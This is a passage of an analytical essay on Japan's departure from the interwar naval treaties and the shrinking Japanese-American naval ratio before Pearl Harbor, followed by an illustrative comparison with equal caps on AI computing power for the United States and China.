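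By the end of August 1942 the United States had commissioned six new battleships, of nominally 35,000 tons each, and Japan two. Japan's ships were much larger, and together they came to 61 per cent of the American tonnage, almost exactly the treaty ratio Japan had rejected. The United States then completed four ships of 45,000 tons in 1943 and 1944, while Japan completed no more, and Japan's new battleship tonnage fell to 33 per cent of the American total.

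### Japan's share of American strength

ibiblio's *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a post-war account of the Japanese navy's planning, gives the staff's own view of the balance. The table sets it beside the treaty limits and the last estimate of the balance before the limits ended.

| Date | Japan as share of United States | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty limits to 1936 | 60% | Permitted tonnage, capital ships | Treaty of 1922 |
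| Treaty limits to 1936 | 64% | Permitted tonnage, all limited types | Treaties of 1922 and 1930 |
| 1936 | About 70% | Tonnage of existing fleets | Zimm |
| December 1941 | About 70% | Ships possessed, Japanese estimate | ibiblio |
| December 1941 | About 75% | Ships fit for action, Japanese estimate | ibiblio |
| 1942 | No figure stated | | |
| 1943 | About 50% | Japanese projection, "most optimistically" | ibiblio |
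| 1944 | 30% or less | Japanese projection | ibiblio |

The rows do not all measure the same thing, and the projections come from an account written after Japan had lost, when it was easy to be pessimistic. But the projections rest on shipbuilding figures that were not in doubt. According to ibiblio, at the end of 1941 America was building or planning over 1.9 million tons of warships and Japan under 320,000, about 17 per cent as much. As these ships were completed, Japan's fleet was bound to fall steeply from 70 per cent of the size of America's.

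Japanese planners saw no way to close the gap with the United States. Their existing programme would add 130,000 tons a year until the end of 1944. They thought 200,000 a year would be difficult and 300,000 the most the whole economy could achieve, even counting converted merchant ships. They believed the United States could build five or six times as much as Japan. They expected an even wider gap in aircraft, with 4,000 new planes going to Japan's navy in 1942 and 47,900 to the American services.

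The balance in the Pacific was better for Japan than these shares suggest, because the United States also kept ships in the Atlantic. The Japanese staff counted eleven American battleships in the Pacific, and Japan had ten. One of the ten was *Hiei*, which Japan had disarmed under the 1930 treaty and then rebuilt.

### The argument for an early war

In late 1941 Japan's navy was about 70 per cent the size of the American fleet, the ratio its planners had wanted since 1907, but they expected to lose that ratio within two years. Under the square law, which treats fighting strength as proportional to the square of fleet size, Japan's strength would fall from 49 per cent of the American fleet's to 25 per cent if the ratio fell to 50 per cent, and to 9 per cent if it fell to 30 per cent. A government that expects such a decline and already thinks war likely has a reason to fight early.

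Japan's military leaders made this argument at three meetings in November 1941. On 1 November the navy minister, Shigetarō Shimada, told ministers and staff officers that the navy had a very good chance in the opening operations and against the American fleet "with the present power ratio", but he had little confidence if the war went into a third year. He added that if Japan negotiated further and failed, it would have to fight later at a great disadvantage. On 4 November Nagano, by then chief of the naval staff, said that the chances were good if the war began in early December, but admitted that Japan had no sure way of forcing the United States and Britain to surrender.

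On 5 November 1941 the army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, told a conference before the Emperor that each day of delay made matters worse. He said Japan could not keep pace with American armament, especially in aircraft. He also pointed to growing American defences in the Philippines, which the freeze on Pacific bases would have restricted had it survived. The United States, Britain, the Netherlands and China were coordinating their defences, he said, and by spring Japan might have to fight the Soviet Union in the north as well. He wanted war in early December unless diplomacy succeeded by midnight on 30 November.

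Japan's falling naval ratio explains the date of the war better than the decision to fight. Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act in July 1940, but Japan did not attack for another seventeen months. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in the summer of 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect stopped selling it oil, and Britain and the Netherlands took similar measures. Japan produced very little oil of its own. Nagano warned that Japan would lose its power to make war if the situation continued. Without fuel, its navy could not have fought, whatever its share of tonnage.

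American officials had long understood that Japan was attracted to the Dutch East Indies for their oil. According to *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism*, a study of American intelligence on Japan, the secretaries of state, war and navy wrote in December 1940 that Japan was considering the conquest of Southeast Asia for its oil and other resources. They thought an attack on the Philippines to stop the American navy from interfering was possible but less likely.

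The war in China lay behind the oil dispute. As Aizawa points out in *Japanese Strategy in the First Phase of the Pacific War*, Japan had been fighting there for four years by November 1941, and its only plan for the wider war also dealt with ending the war in China. The United States wanted Japanese troops out of China, and Japan's army would not give up what it had fought for. If the two governments had settled this, the shrinking naval ratio would have worried Japanese admirals but probably not caused a war. Without a settlement, the admirals could see from the ratio that waiting would only make the war harder.

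### The forecasts of 1934 and 1936

Two days before Japan gave notice in December 1934, Ambassador Grew predicted that it would "under no circumstances" invite a naval race. He called this guesswork, but he thought Japan could not afford parity given its military budget, its debts and its heavy spending in Manchuria. He also thought its leaders were skilled enough at propaganda to talk the public out of demanding parity. He expected new Japanese proposals within two years and a compromise once the United States had built up to its treaty limits.

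Grew was right that Japan could not afford parity, and it never tried to match the Americans ship for ship. The National Interest's *71,000 Tons of Total Terror* argues that Japan barely had the industry to build the first *Yamato*s and the support ships they needed. But Grew assumed that Japan would not enter a race it could not win. Instead, the expense became an argument for building fewer, larger ships. The navy had already chosen to compete on quality, and had given its designers the order two months before he wrote.

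His forecast of a compromise was never fairly tested, because the Americans did not expect to reach their 1936 treaty strength until 1942. By then the treaties had lapsed, and the United States and Japan were at war.

Grew also argued that preparedness would deter Japan. He reported the Soviet ambassador's account of a prominent Japanese who credited Soviet military preparations with preventing an attack on the Soviet Far East. In 1941, however, most of the new American fleet was still on the slipways or on paper, which gave Japan a reason to attack before the ships were ready. Grew had quoted a warning about this from General Douglas MacArthur, then the army's chief of staff, that a "feverish effort to create" armies and navies "when once a crisis is imminent simply provokes attack".

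Ambassador Saito assured Hull on 29 December 1934 that Japan had no intention of "naval aggrandisement". The navy's 1937 programme contradicted this assurance. When Japan left the conference in January 1936, Tokyo newspapers declared that the country was not afraid of a naval race and looked forward to a boom in the arms industry, while financiers worried about the budget, according to Papers Past. Japan did take part in a race, but the newspapers were wrong to be unafraid of it, since by November 1941 the army's chief of staff was citing it as a reason for war.

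American forecasts were more accurate about shipbuilding than about its consequences. Congressman Vinson promised five American ships for every three Japanese ones, a pledge that also appears in Papers Past's *Ratio Demands*. By the end of 1941, the ratio of tonnage under construction or in planning was closer to eighteen to three. The *Washington Post* had found "no cause for excitement" in Japan's walkout, according to the U.S. Naval Institute history. The Americans and the British won the race that followed, but most of the ships they won it with entered service after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

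## Could an equal ceiling have kept Japan in the treaties?

The treaties allowed Japan 64 per cent of the American tonnage. By late 1941 its naval planners expected to have 30 per cent or less of American strength by 1944. Limits had protected Japan from American industry better than unrestricted building did, so its departure looks like a mistake that different terms might have prevented. Historians disagree about whether any terms would have kept Japan in the treaties. The question matters most if the failure of the second London conference began a naval race that ended in the attack of December 1941, an insight the U.S. Naval Institute history credits to Pelz's *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974).

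### Three possible concessions

Britain and the United States could have made any of three concessions, which diplomats in 1934 often failed to distinguish. They could have recognised Japan's equal right to decide on its own defence while keeping the existing limits, raised Japan's share without making it equal, or accepted one ceiling for all three navies. The table applies each concession to the total tonnage permitted by the treaties of 1922 and 1930. It sets the equal ceiling at the American level for illustration, because Japan never named a figure.

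| Concession | Japan's permitted tonnage | Increase | Outcome in 1934–36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of right, with the existing limits | 763,050 | 0 | Britain offered it and Japan refused |
| A share of 70 per cent | 830,340 | 67,290 | Nobody offered it |
| An equal ceiling at the American level | 1,186,200 | 423,150 | Britain and the United States refused any equal ceiling |

Raising Japan's limit to 70 per cent of the American one, the share its navy had wanted since 1907, would have added the tonnage of about two battleships of the maximum size, less than a sixth of what an equal ceiling would have added. The powers could also have reached 70 per cent by leaving Japan's limit alone and lowering the American one by about 96,000 tons, roughly what the Americans had not yet built. The freeze on existing fleets that the foreign minister, Hirota, suggested in September 1934 would have had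 much the same effect.

The negotiators properly tested only the first concession, which Britain offered in the "middle course" and Japan turned down. No one backed a higher share for Japan. The American instructions ruled out any increase, and the Japanese delegation rejected every ratio, including a rumoured 5:4:4 that would have given Japan 80 per cent of the British figure. The British "sloping line" came nearest to a higher share, since it would have let Japan close part of the gap after 1942, but Japan never formally answered it.

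### Why the ratio lasted until 1934

Japan accepted an inferior share for almost thirteen years before it gave notice. Oh (2025) points out that this is odd if rising powers respond to humiliation with aggression. The Paris peace conference rejected Japan's proposal on racial equality in 1919, and the United States barred Japanese immigrants in 1924. Yet Japan accepted the ratio after the first of these events and stayed committed to it after the second, until 1930. Japan did resent its inferior status, but that resentment alone cannot explain why it left when it did.

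The freeze on Pacific bases made the 1922 bargain militarily valuable to Japan. The U.S. Naval Institute history makes this point, drawing on *Kaigun* (1997), David Evans and Mark Peattie's study of the Japanese navy. The Americans also left much of their allowance unused.

Civilian leaders could still overrule their admirals. At Washington the diplomats had kept naval officers as technical advisers, and in 1930 Hamaguchi prevailed over the naval staff. Codebreaking also gave the hosts unusually good information at both conferences. In 1930 the British were reading both Japanese and American telegrams.

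Naval limits had also appealed to governments in the 1920s because politicians and economists thought that lower military spending would bring prosperity. By the mid-1930s, according to the U.S. Naval Institute history, they had learned that government borrowing could revive an economy even when it paid for warships, and the revival came fastest in Japan. A treaty that saved money therefore appealed less to cabinets.

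Most of these supports had weakened by 1934. Roosevelt was building up to the treaty limits, Ōsumi had purged the officers who favoured limitation, and longer-range ships had made distance a poorer defence. The permitted ratio had barely changed, so a concession on tonnage would have left most of these changes in place.

### Was equality a demand made to be refused?

According to one explanation, the Japanese navy wanted freedom to build and asked for equality because it knew the other powers would refuse. This explanation holds only if the navy meant to end the Washington treaty whatever happened in London and Japan was unwilling to sign a treaty even on its own terms.

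The evidence for the first is strong. In January 1934 the navy minister told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that Japan would serve notice within the year to change the ratios and considered parity necessary for defence, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Parity Demanded* (1934). That was two months before Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act and nine months before Yamamoto reached London. Asada's *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (1993) traces this policy to the growing opposition of Naval General Staff officers to the Navy Ministry's acceptance of limits after 1922.

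Trotter (1974), in *Tentative Steps for an Anglo-Japanese Rapprochement in 1934*, adds two details that are more damaging. Japan was building ships in 1934 that it could not have launched on schedule in 1937 without ending the Washington treaty. And on 7 September 1934, the day the government decided its policy, when asked about Japan's conditions for ending the treaties, Hirota answered, "We must terminate them, no matter how much the powers agree to our proposals." His soothing remarks to diplomats that month may therefore be poor evidence of what his government would have accepted.

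None of this shows that Japan would have refused a new treaty with an equal ceiling. Simon told Matsudaira that a new agreement could replace the old one, and Hirota's words are consistent with a plan to end the 1922 treaty first and bargain afterwards. The ships that Trotter mentions did not fit within Japan's old allowance, but a higher ceiling would have made room for them. The staff's order for the *Yamato* design in October 1934 is harder to reconcile with a sincere offer to abolish or sharply reduce battleships, though it did not commit the navy to building the ships.

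Japan's refusal of binding programmes does little to show whether it sincerely wanted equality or wanted no limits at all, since it would have refused them in either case. The same is true of its reluctance to limit types of ship without limiting totals, because such a treaty would have been bad for Japan whatever its motives.

The officers seem to have believed their own arguments for equality. *Return to great power competition* finds that the navy's booklets and pamphlets gave the public remarkably full information and accurately reflected what serving officers thought. That makes a pure bluff less likely, although an officer could believe that Japan deserved equality and still hope the demand would be refused, leaving the navy free to build.

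Refusing was also against the navy's interest. Under a ceiling at the American treaty level, Congress could not have passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act of 1940 without breaking or suspending the treaty. Japan needed a limit on American building far more than it needed freedom to build. The Treaty Faction had understood this in 1928, but its leading officers had left the navy by the time of the London talks. The historian J. Charles Schencking, reviewing Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor*, says that many Japanese naval leaders planned battles in intricate detail but failed to grasp, or chose to ignore, the role of industrial production and logistics in a long war. Officers who thought this way could have seen the end of all limits as a gain.

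Britain and the United States could have tested Japan's sincerity by accepting an equal ceiling on condition that Japan named the tonnage and signed strict limits on battleships. A refusal would have shown everyone, including the British public whose opinion worried MacDonald, that the offer was a pretext. But each side waited for the other to move first. The sincerity of the offer remains unproved, though Japan's decision to end the old treaty is very well documented.

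### Would recognition have been enough?

A more hopeful explanation is that Japan mainly wanted the other powers to recognise it as an equal and would have built little if they had. The best evidence is Matsudaira's assurance that Japan would never build up to a common limit. But that assurance is convincing only if someone in Tokyo could have kept it for several years, through changes of cabinet and whatever the American navy did.

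Officials repeated the assurance with a condition attached. When Japan left the conference in January 1936, a spokesman renewed it, then began his next remark with "Unless naval competition is created by others", according to the newspaper report *Naval Policy*. The Americans were already building up to the treaty limits, so the competition that would release Japan from its promise was under way.

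The moderates were also in a weak position to enforce restraint. Trotter records that in November 1933 Saionji, whose support had helped to carry the 1930 treaty, said he would like to remove Prince Fushimi, the chief of the naval staff, "by some means or other". He did not succeed. The same month Admiral Okada complained about the young officers who were trying to win over the navy. Okada became prime minister the following summer, and within weeks his cabinet adopted the navy's policy. If Okada could not resist a demand to leave the treaties, he or his successors would have struggled to stop the navy from building up to a limit that a treaty expressly allowed.

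Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, blames the system of government. He argues that leaving arms control was strategically rational for the navy as an institution, because its duty was to oppose limits that endangered national security, and by the mid-1930s the treaty limits did. In his view, the government should have put diplomacy first, but it gave way because of flaws in civil-military relations that dated from the early Meiji era, the decades after 1868. In a talk announced in Meiji University's *Workshop with Dr. Lionel Fatton* (2017), he added that the government had overreacted to a limited American threat.

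If Fatton is right, a concession from abroad could have helped only by strengthening the people in Tokyo who wanted to resist the navy. Craigie made this case in November 1934, after most of them had lost their posts. But Japanese governments accepted inferior shares in 1922 and 1930 despite the constitutional flaws that Fatton describes, so those flaws alone cannot explain the different result in 1934. The purge, the murder of politicians and the army's success in Manchuria made them much more serious. Leaving the treaties was also not the only rational course for a navy, since Nomura's committee had argued the opposite in 1928.

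The strained budget gives this hopeful view only partial support. Grew expected the cost of a naval race to bring Japan back to the table, but the navy saw the expense differently. According to Schencking, Asada suggests that the navy's faith in big ships and a decisive battle helped it justify its enormous requests for money. Recognition of equality without the ships to match would have pleased the newspapers and the Foreign Office, but would have given the naval staff much less of what it wanted.

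Even so, an equal ceiling would not quickly have produced equal fleets. At the 130,000 tons a year that Japanese planners counted on in 1941, Japan would have needed more than three years to add the 423,150 tons between its treaty limit and the American one, even without replacing any old ships. If the Americans had kept building up to their limit, Britain and the United States would have lost little in the short run. The danger would have come later, and a treaty of limited length could have reduced it. Hull's instructions for the 1935 conference would have allowed a treaty that lasted only until the end of 1942.

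But the same instructions ruled out parity even on paper, so keeping Japan in the treaties would have required a change of policy in Washington as well as restraint in Tokyo. The U.S. Naval Institute history suggests that the Western governments also did little to prevent failure. Roosevelt sent a senior diplomat and the head of the navy instead of the cabinet secretaries who had gone to London in 1930, and Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, took no part in the conference. Both governments had plans for managing without Japan, and neither leader staked his prestige on keeping it in.

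### Had the Pacific settlement already failed?

Goldman (1994), in *Sunken Treaties*, distinguishes two strategies of arms control. One combines limits on forces with the settlement of political disputes, and the other sets only technical limits. The Washington conference used the first, producing the naval treaty together with political pacts on the Pacific and China. On this reading, the conquest of Manchuria destroyed the political half of the settlement, and no tonnage formula could have repaired it.

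British and American leaders talked in these terms in private. According to the U.S. State Department's minutes of 23 November 1934, Simon said he had told Matsudaira that Japan was proposing to end the whole system on which peace in the Pacific rested. Davis joked that Japan had already plucked several feathers from the Washington bird, and MacDonald replied that the fowl was in the pot. MacDonald also said that a refusal to renew the 1930 treaty would have been far less serious than the end of the 1922 one.

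The dates fit the theory less well. The Japanese army began to seize Manchuria in September 1931, but Japan did not give notice under the naval treaty until more than three years later. In December 1936 it was still using the escalator clause to keep its old submarines legally. Naval limits could evidently last for some time after the political settlement broke down. The quarrel over the ratio also began before the conquest of Manchuria.

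The record does not show that no tonnage formula could have worked, since it contains no serious attempt that failed because of China. Britain's idea of a non-aggression pact went no further than soundings. Matsudaira's offer to continue the four-power pact was worth little by itself, since, as Trotter notes, any party could leave the pact at a year's notice from 1933. In Goldman's terms, the diplomats of 1934 pursued a technical agreement and treated the political disputes mainly as reasons for caution.

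A political agreement would have been harder to reach than a naval one. Japan would have had to limit its aims in China, or the United States would have had to accept Japan's conquests there. The two governments could not settle that question in 1941 with war in prospect, and nothing in the record of 1934 suggests they were closer to settling it then. The failure in Manchuria is a better explanation of why an agreement was unlikely to last than of why the talks broke down.

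### When a concession might have worked

The higher share had its best chance of keeping Japan in the treaties before 1934. In London in 1930, Japan's allowance of heavy cruisers fell 17,600 tons short of 70 per cent, less than the tonnage of two ships of the maximum size. Opponents of the treaty based their campaign largely on that gap. Closing it would have met two of the navy's three conditions almost in full and weakened the Fleet Faction's public case.

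Two more cruisers might not have satisfied Kanji Katō, who had come to think that even 70 per cent was too little. But his position may not have been as fixed as it later appeared. According to the National Diet Library, people at one point thought he had accepted the compromise, before he tried to persuade the Emperor to block it. The extra cruisers would have been a small concession for the United States, although the American naval officers testifying against the treaty as it stood would have fought it.

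By 1934 an equal ceiling was probably the only limit on fleet size that the Japanese navy would have accepted, and only if each navy remained free to set its own building programme. Japan might have signed such a treaty if the other powers had offered it, because its Foreign Office wanted one and the navy would have found it awkward to reject its own demand in public. It is harder to imagine the treaty keeping Japan's fleet near the old ratios of 60 or 70 per cent, which was the purpose of the treaties for Britain and the United States.

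The treaty would also have been short-lived. Hall concludes that the breakdown showed how vulnerable a limitation system is when it does not cover all regions and kinds of weapon. A common ceiling for three navies would have left out Germany and the Soviet Union, and Hull acknowledged in his instructions that the size of the Soviet fleet would affect what Japan built. War began in Europe 32 months after the old limits expired, and the fall of France led Congress in July 1940 to vote for a fleet too large for any ceiling near the treaty level.

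An equal ceiling agreed in 1935 or 1936 might therefore have lasted until about 1940. With strict limits on battleships, it would have prevented *Yamato* and the American move to larger ships in response, and the Japanese staff would have had less reason to fear the naval balance in 1943. It would not have affected the oil embargo or the war in China, which began in July 1937 and would have strained the new treaty in its first year.

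## Equal ceilings on AI computing power for the United States and China

If the United States and China ever negotiate a limit on artificial intelligence, they will face the question of whether both sides should have the same ceiling, which divided the naval powers in 1934. The closest equivalent to a fleet's tonnage is compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. Compute comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A compute cap is an agreed limit on this computing power.

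A cap could take either of the forms that the naval treaties used. A quantitative cap would limit the total compute a country holds, as the Washington treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships. A qualitative cap would limit the compute that goes into one training run, the process in which an AI model learns from data, as the 35,000-ton rule limited the size of a single ship. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

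### How much compute each country has

Chips differ in power, so analysts convert them to a common unit. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. One of Google's recent chips has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

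The United States is far ahead by every measure, but the size of its lead depends on what analysts count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *America's Stunning AI Advantage* gives Epoch's figures by year. The American share was 60 to 63 per cent from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many were weaker models. Pilz and his colleagues, who counted only large AI supercomputers, had put the American share at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15.

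The gap is wider when measured by ownership. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, by Epoch AI's count. The Chinese figure excludes compute that Chinese firms rent abroad and chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of all the compute in China.

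These estimates give rough totals for the end of 2025. Epoch puts Google's holding at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 20 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says that roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, or about 15 million. If 660,000 was a third of China's total, China had about 2 million. Uncertainty over smuggling alone puts the Chinese figure between 1.5 and 2.8 million. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) also warn that data on Chinese computing clusters are lower bounds, because China publishes little about them.

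Both countries have added a great deal of computing power since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, as much as China's whole stock nine months earlier. The ratio between the two countries has changed less than the amounts, so the 2025 totals remain a fair guide to the gap, at about 7.5 to 1. Some estimates are higher, such as the roughly 16 to 1 in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

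### American control over China's supply

American policy accounts for part of the gap. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports. By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell China the more powerful H200.

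On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to rented compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. They also need one to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The rule does not yet cover data centres in the United States.

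ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates that Chinese firms rented about a fifth of their compute in November. It estimates that rented machines made up a third of what they could use to train the most advanced models, the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. It calls these numbers illustrative. It also calculates that every ten percentage points of rented compute the rule stops would delay China's most advanced computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

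American export law now partly determines how much computing power China can obtain, so it would also affect how much China gained from a higher ceiling. Britain and the United States had no such influence over Japan's navy in 1934, because Japan built its warships in its own yards.

### What the two governments have said

In 2026 the United States and China talked about accidents, testing and human control, not about how much compute either side may hold. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they added a channel for reporting AI incidents at their second meeting, in Washington in September. China's Foreign Ministry described the talks as a dialogue on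 risks and benefits and said the next round would be in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Head Topics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). The two countries' leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

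Trump rejected anything more restrictive on the same visit. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* quotes him telling the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI and would not allow it. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

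China's position leaves more room for international rules. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Beijing wanted the United Nations to have a central role, and that the dialogue with Washington rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). These words suggest that China, like Japan in the 1930s, would resist a treaty that openly gave it a lower limit. This is only an inference, because Chinese diplomats use the same phrases about trade and many other subjects, and Guo did not ask for equal compute.

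The dispute over chip exports remains separate from the AI talks. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that keeping chip exports out of the talks might improve the atmosphere, and in Shenzhen neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account mentioned them. A cap on computing power would bring the two subjects together. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that relations allow.

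### Proposals that set one threshold for everyone

Researchers outside government have drafted much stricter rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that warns against building AI more capable than humans, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its draft limits training compute through two thresholds that apply to every party. An executive council of the United States and China would lead the agreement and could admit other countries. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and compliance checks.

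The draft would also have the parties locate existing AI chips, gather them at known sites, track new production and monitor how the chips were used. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access. Countries that did not join would face sanctions, visa bans, and controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

An equal threshold for training runs resembles the limits on ship size that survived in the naval treaty of 1936. Neither government would have to defend a lower limit at home, but American companies would at first give up more large training runs because they have far more compute for them. Japan's objection in 1936, that such limits lead to a race in numbers, would also apply. A country could do more runs below the threshold or use its chips to run more copies of finished models. Monitoring every large group of chips, as the draft proposes, would reveal such a race but would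 not by itself prevent it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the stronger country carries nearly all the obligations. An American company, working with its government, develops a system that can automate almost all remote work. China threatens war because it fears that the Americans will use the system to race ahead, and the two sides agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. The monitoring applies mostly to the United States, which holds about 80 per cent of the world's chips in the scenario. Such an agreement would aim to slow the leader without promising equality. China might also receive older AI models or a share of the economic gains.

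### Three ceilings

Neither government has proposed a ceiling on national compute, so the next table is only an illustration. It applies three possible ceilings, each the same for both countries, to the rounded totals for the end of 2025, which are 15 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China. One ceiling is at China's total, one is at the American total, and one is midway between them.

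| Common ceiling (H100-equivalents) | United States | China | Two-country total if both fill the ceiling | Change from the present total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | removes 13 million (87%) | no change | 4 million | −13 million |
| 8.5 million | removes 6.5 million (43%) | may add 6.5 million (325%) | 17 million | 0 |
| 15 million | no change | may add 13 million (650%) | 30 million | +13 million |

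As with battleships, American cuts and permitted Chinese growth add up to the same total for any ceiling between the two countries' levels, in this case 13 million. The adjustment is much harsher than the naval one because the starting gap is much larger.

| | Capital ships (limits of 1922) | AI compute (end of 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger party to weaker | 1.7 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Stronger party's cut at the weaker party's level | 40% | 87% |
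| Weaker party's permitted growth at the stronger party's level | 67% | 650% |
| Midway ceiling: cut for one, growth for the other | 20% and 33% | 43% and 325% |

The naval column gives permitted tonnage, and the compute column gives what each country has installed. In the 1930s the United States had about nine times Japan's share of world industrial production, but the treaty held its lead in battleships to five to three. Today's compute gap is close to that industrial gap, and no treaty has narrowed it. Under the 5:3 ratio that Japan resented, an American compute limit of 15 million would allow China 9 million, four and a half times what it had at the end of 2025. A ratio that froze the present balance would be 5 to 0.67, and Beijing could hardly present that to its public as respect and reciprocity.

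Even the highest ceiling would severely restrict the United States. It would require no immediate cuts, but American companies would have to stop expanding in an industry whose output doubles every nine months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against about $102 billion for the main Chinese ones. Under a fixed ceiling, the American companies could use much of that money only to replace older chips.

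### Permitted compute and installed compute

An equal ceiling on computing power would leave only China, the weaker power, with room to build up to its limit, whereas under the naval treaties the stronger power, the United States, had that room.

China could not fill that headroom quickly with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

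The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that sales of three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so even the midway ceiling would allow China to add more than twice the compute of those three million chips. China would be unable to use most of that allowance unless the United States sold it the chips.

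In 1934 Matsudaira assured the British that Japan would never build up to a common limit, but they had only his word for it. A shortage of chips would be a better guarantee than a promise that China would stay below an equal ceiling, but it would last only as long as the export controls and Huawei's difficulties. Trump has already suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. A Chinese government that accepted an equal ceiling would have good reason to ask for an end to the controls in the same treaty, and it could insist, as Ambassador Saito did in 1934, that equality had to be more than theoretical.

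### Would equal compute mean equal security?

Norman Davis argued in 1936 that equal fleets would leave the powers unequally secure, because their distances, coasts and bases differed. Most of that argument does not apply to computing power, because a fleet grows weaker as it moves away from its base, while a Chinese engineer can train a model in Malaysia almost as easily as in Shanghai.

Monsell's argument about Britain's worldwide duties carries over better to computing power. American data centres serve customers all over the world. Large cloud companies rent out chips and also use them for their own research and for products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI developers do not use much of the world's AI compute. The United States could say that it needs more computing power because it supplies more, and that an equal cap would mostly shut down commercial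 services. China could reply that it has four times as many people to serve. Battleships had no civilian work, so the delegates in London never had to decide how much of a fleet was commercial.

The value of a lead in compute also works differently from a lead in ships. Heffernan reports an analysis by the Institute for Progress in which a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would put American models about 13 months ahead of Chinese ones, if Chinese companies did not learn from American models. Suppose that both sides' compute grows at the same steady rate. The lead in months is then proportional to the logarithm of the ratio r between them:

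lead = 13 × ln(r) / ln(16)

A compute ratio of 7.5 to 1 would give the United States a lead of about nine and a half months, and 5 to 3 would give about two and a half. Under the square law of naval combat, a fleet with a 5:3 advantage in numbers is 2.8 times as strong. These rough estimates suggest that a moderate advantage in compute improves models much less than the same advantage in battleships strengthened a fleet. Compute matters more after training, because the number of copies of a model that a country can run rises in proportion to its compute. At 5:3 the United States could run five AI workers for every three in China.

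Equal compute would probably give the two countries models of similar capability, so the American objection would be less about geography than about fear of what Beijing might do with an equally capable AI. Saito suspected the same motive behind the Anglo-American case in 1934. But China has as much reason to fear what Washington might do with a lead.

### Counting ships and counting chips

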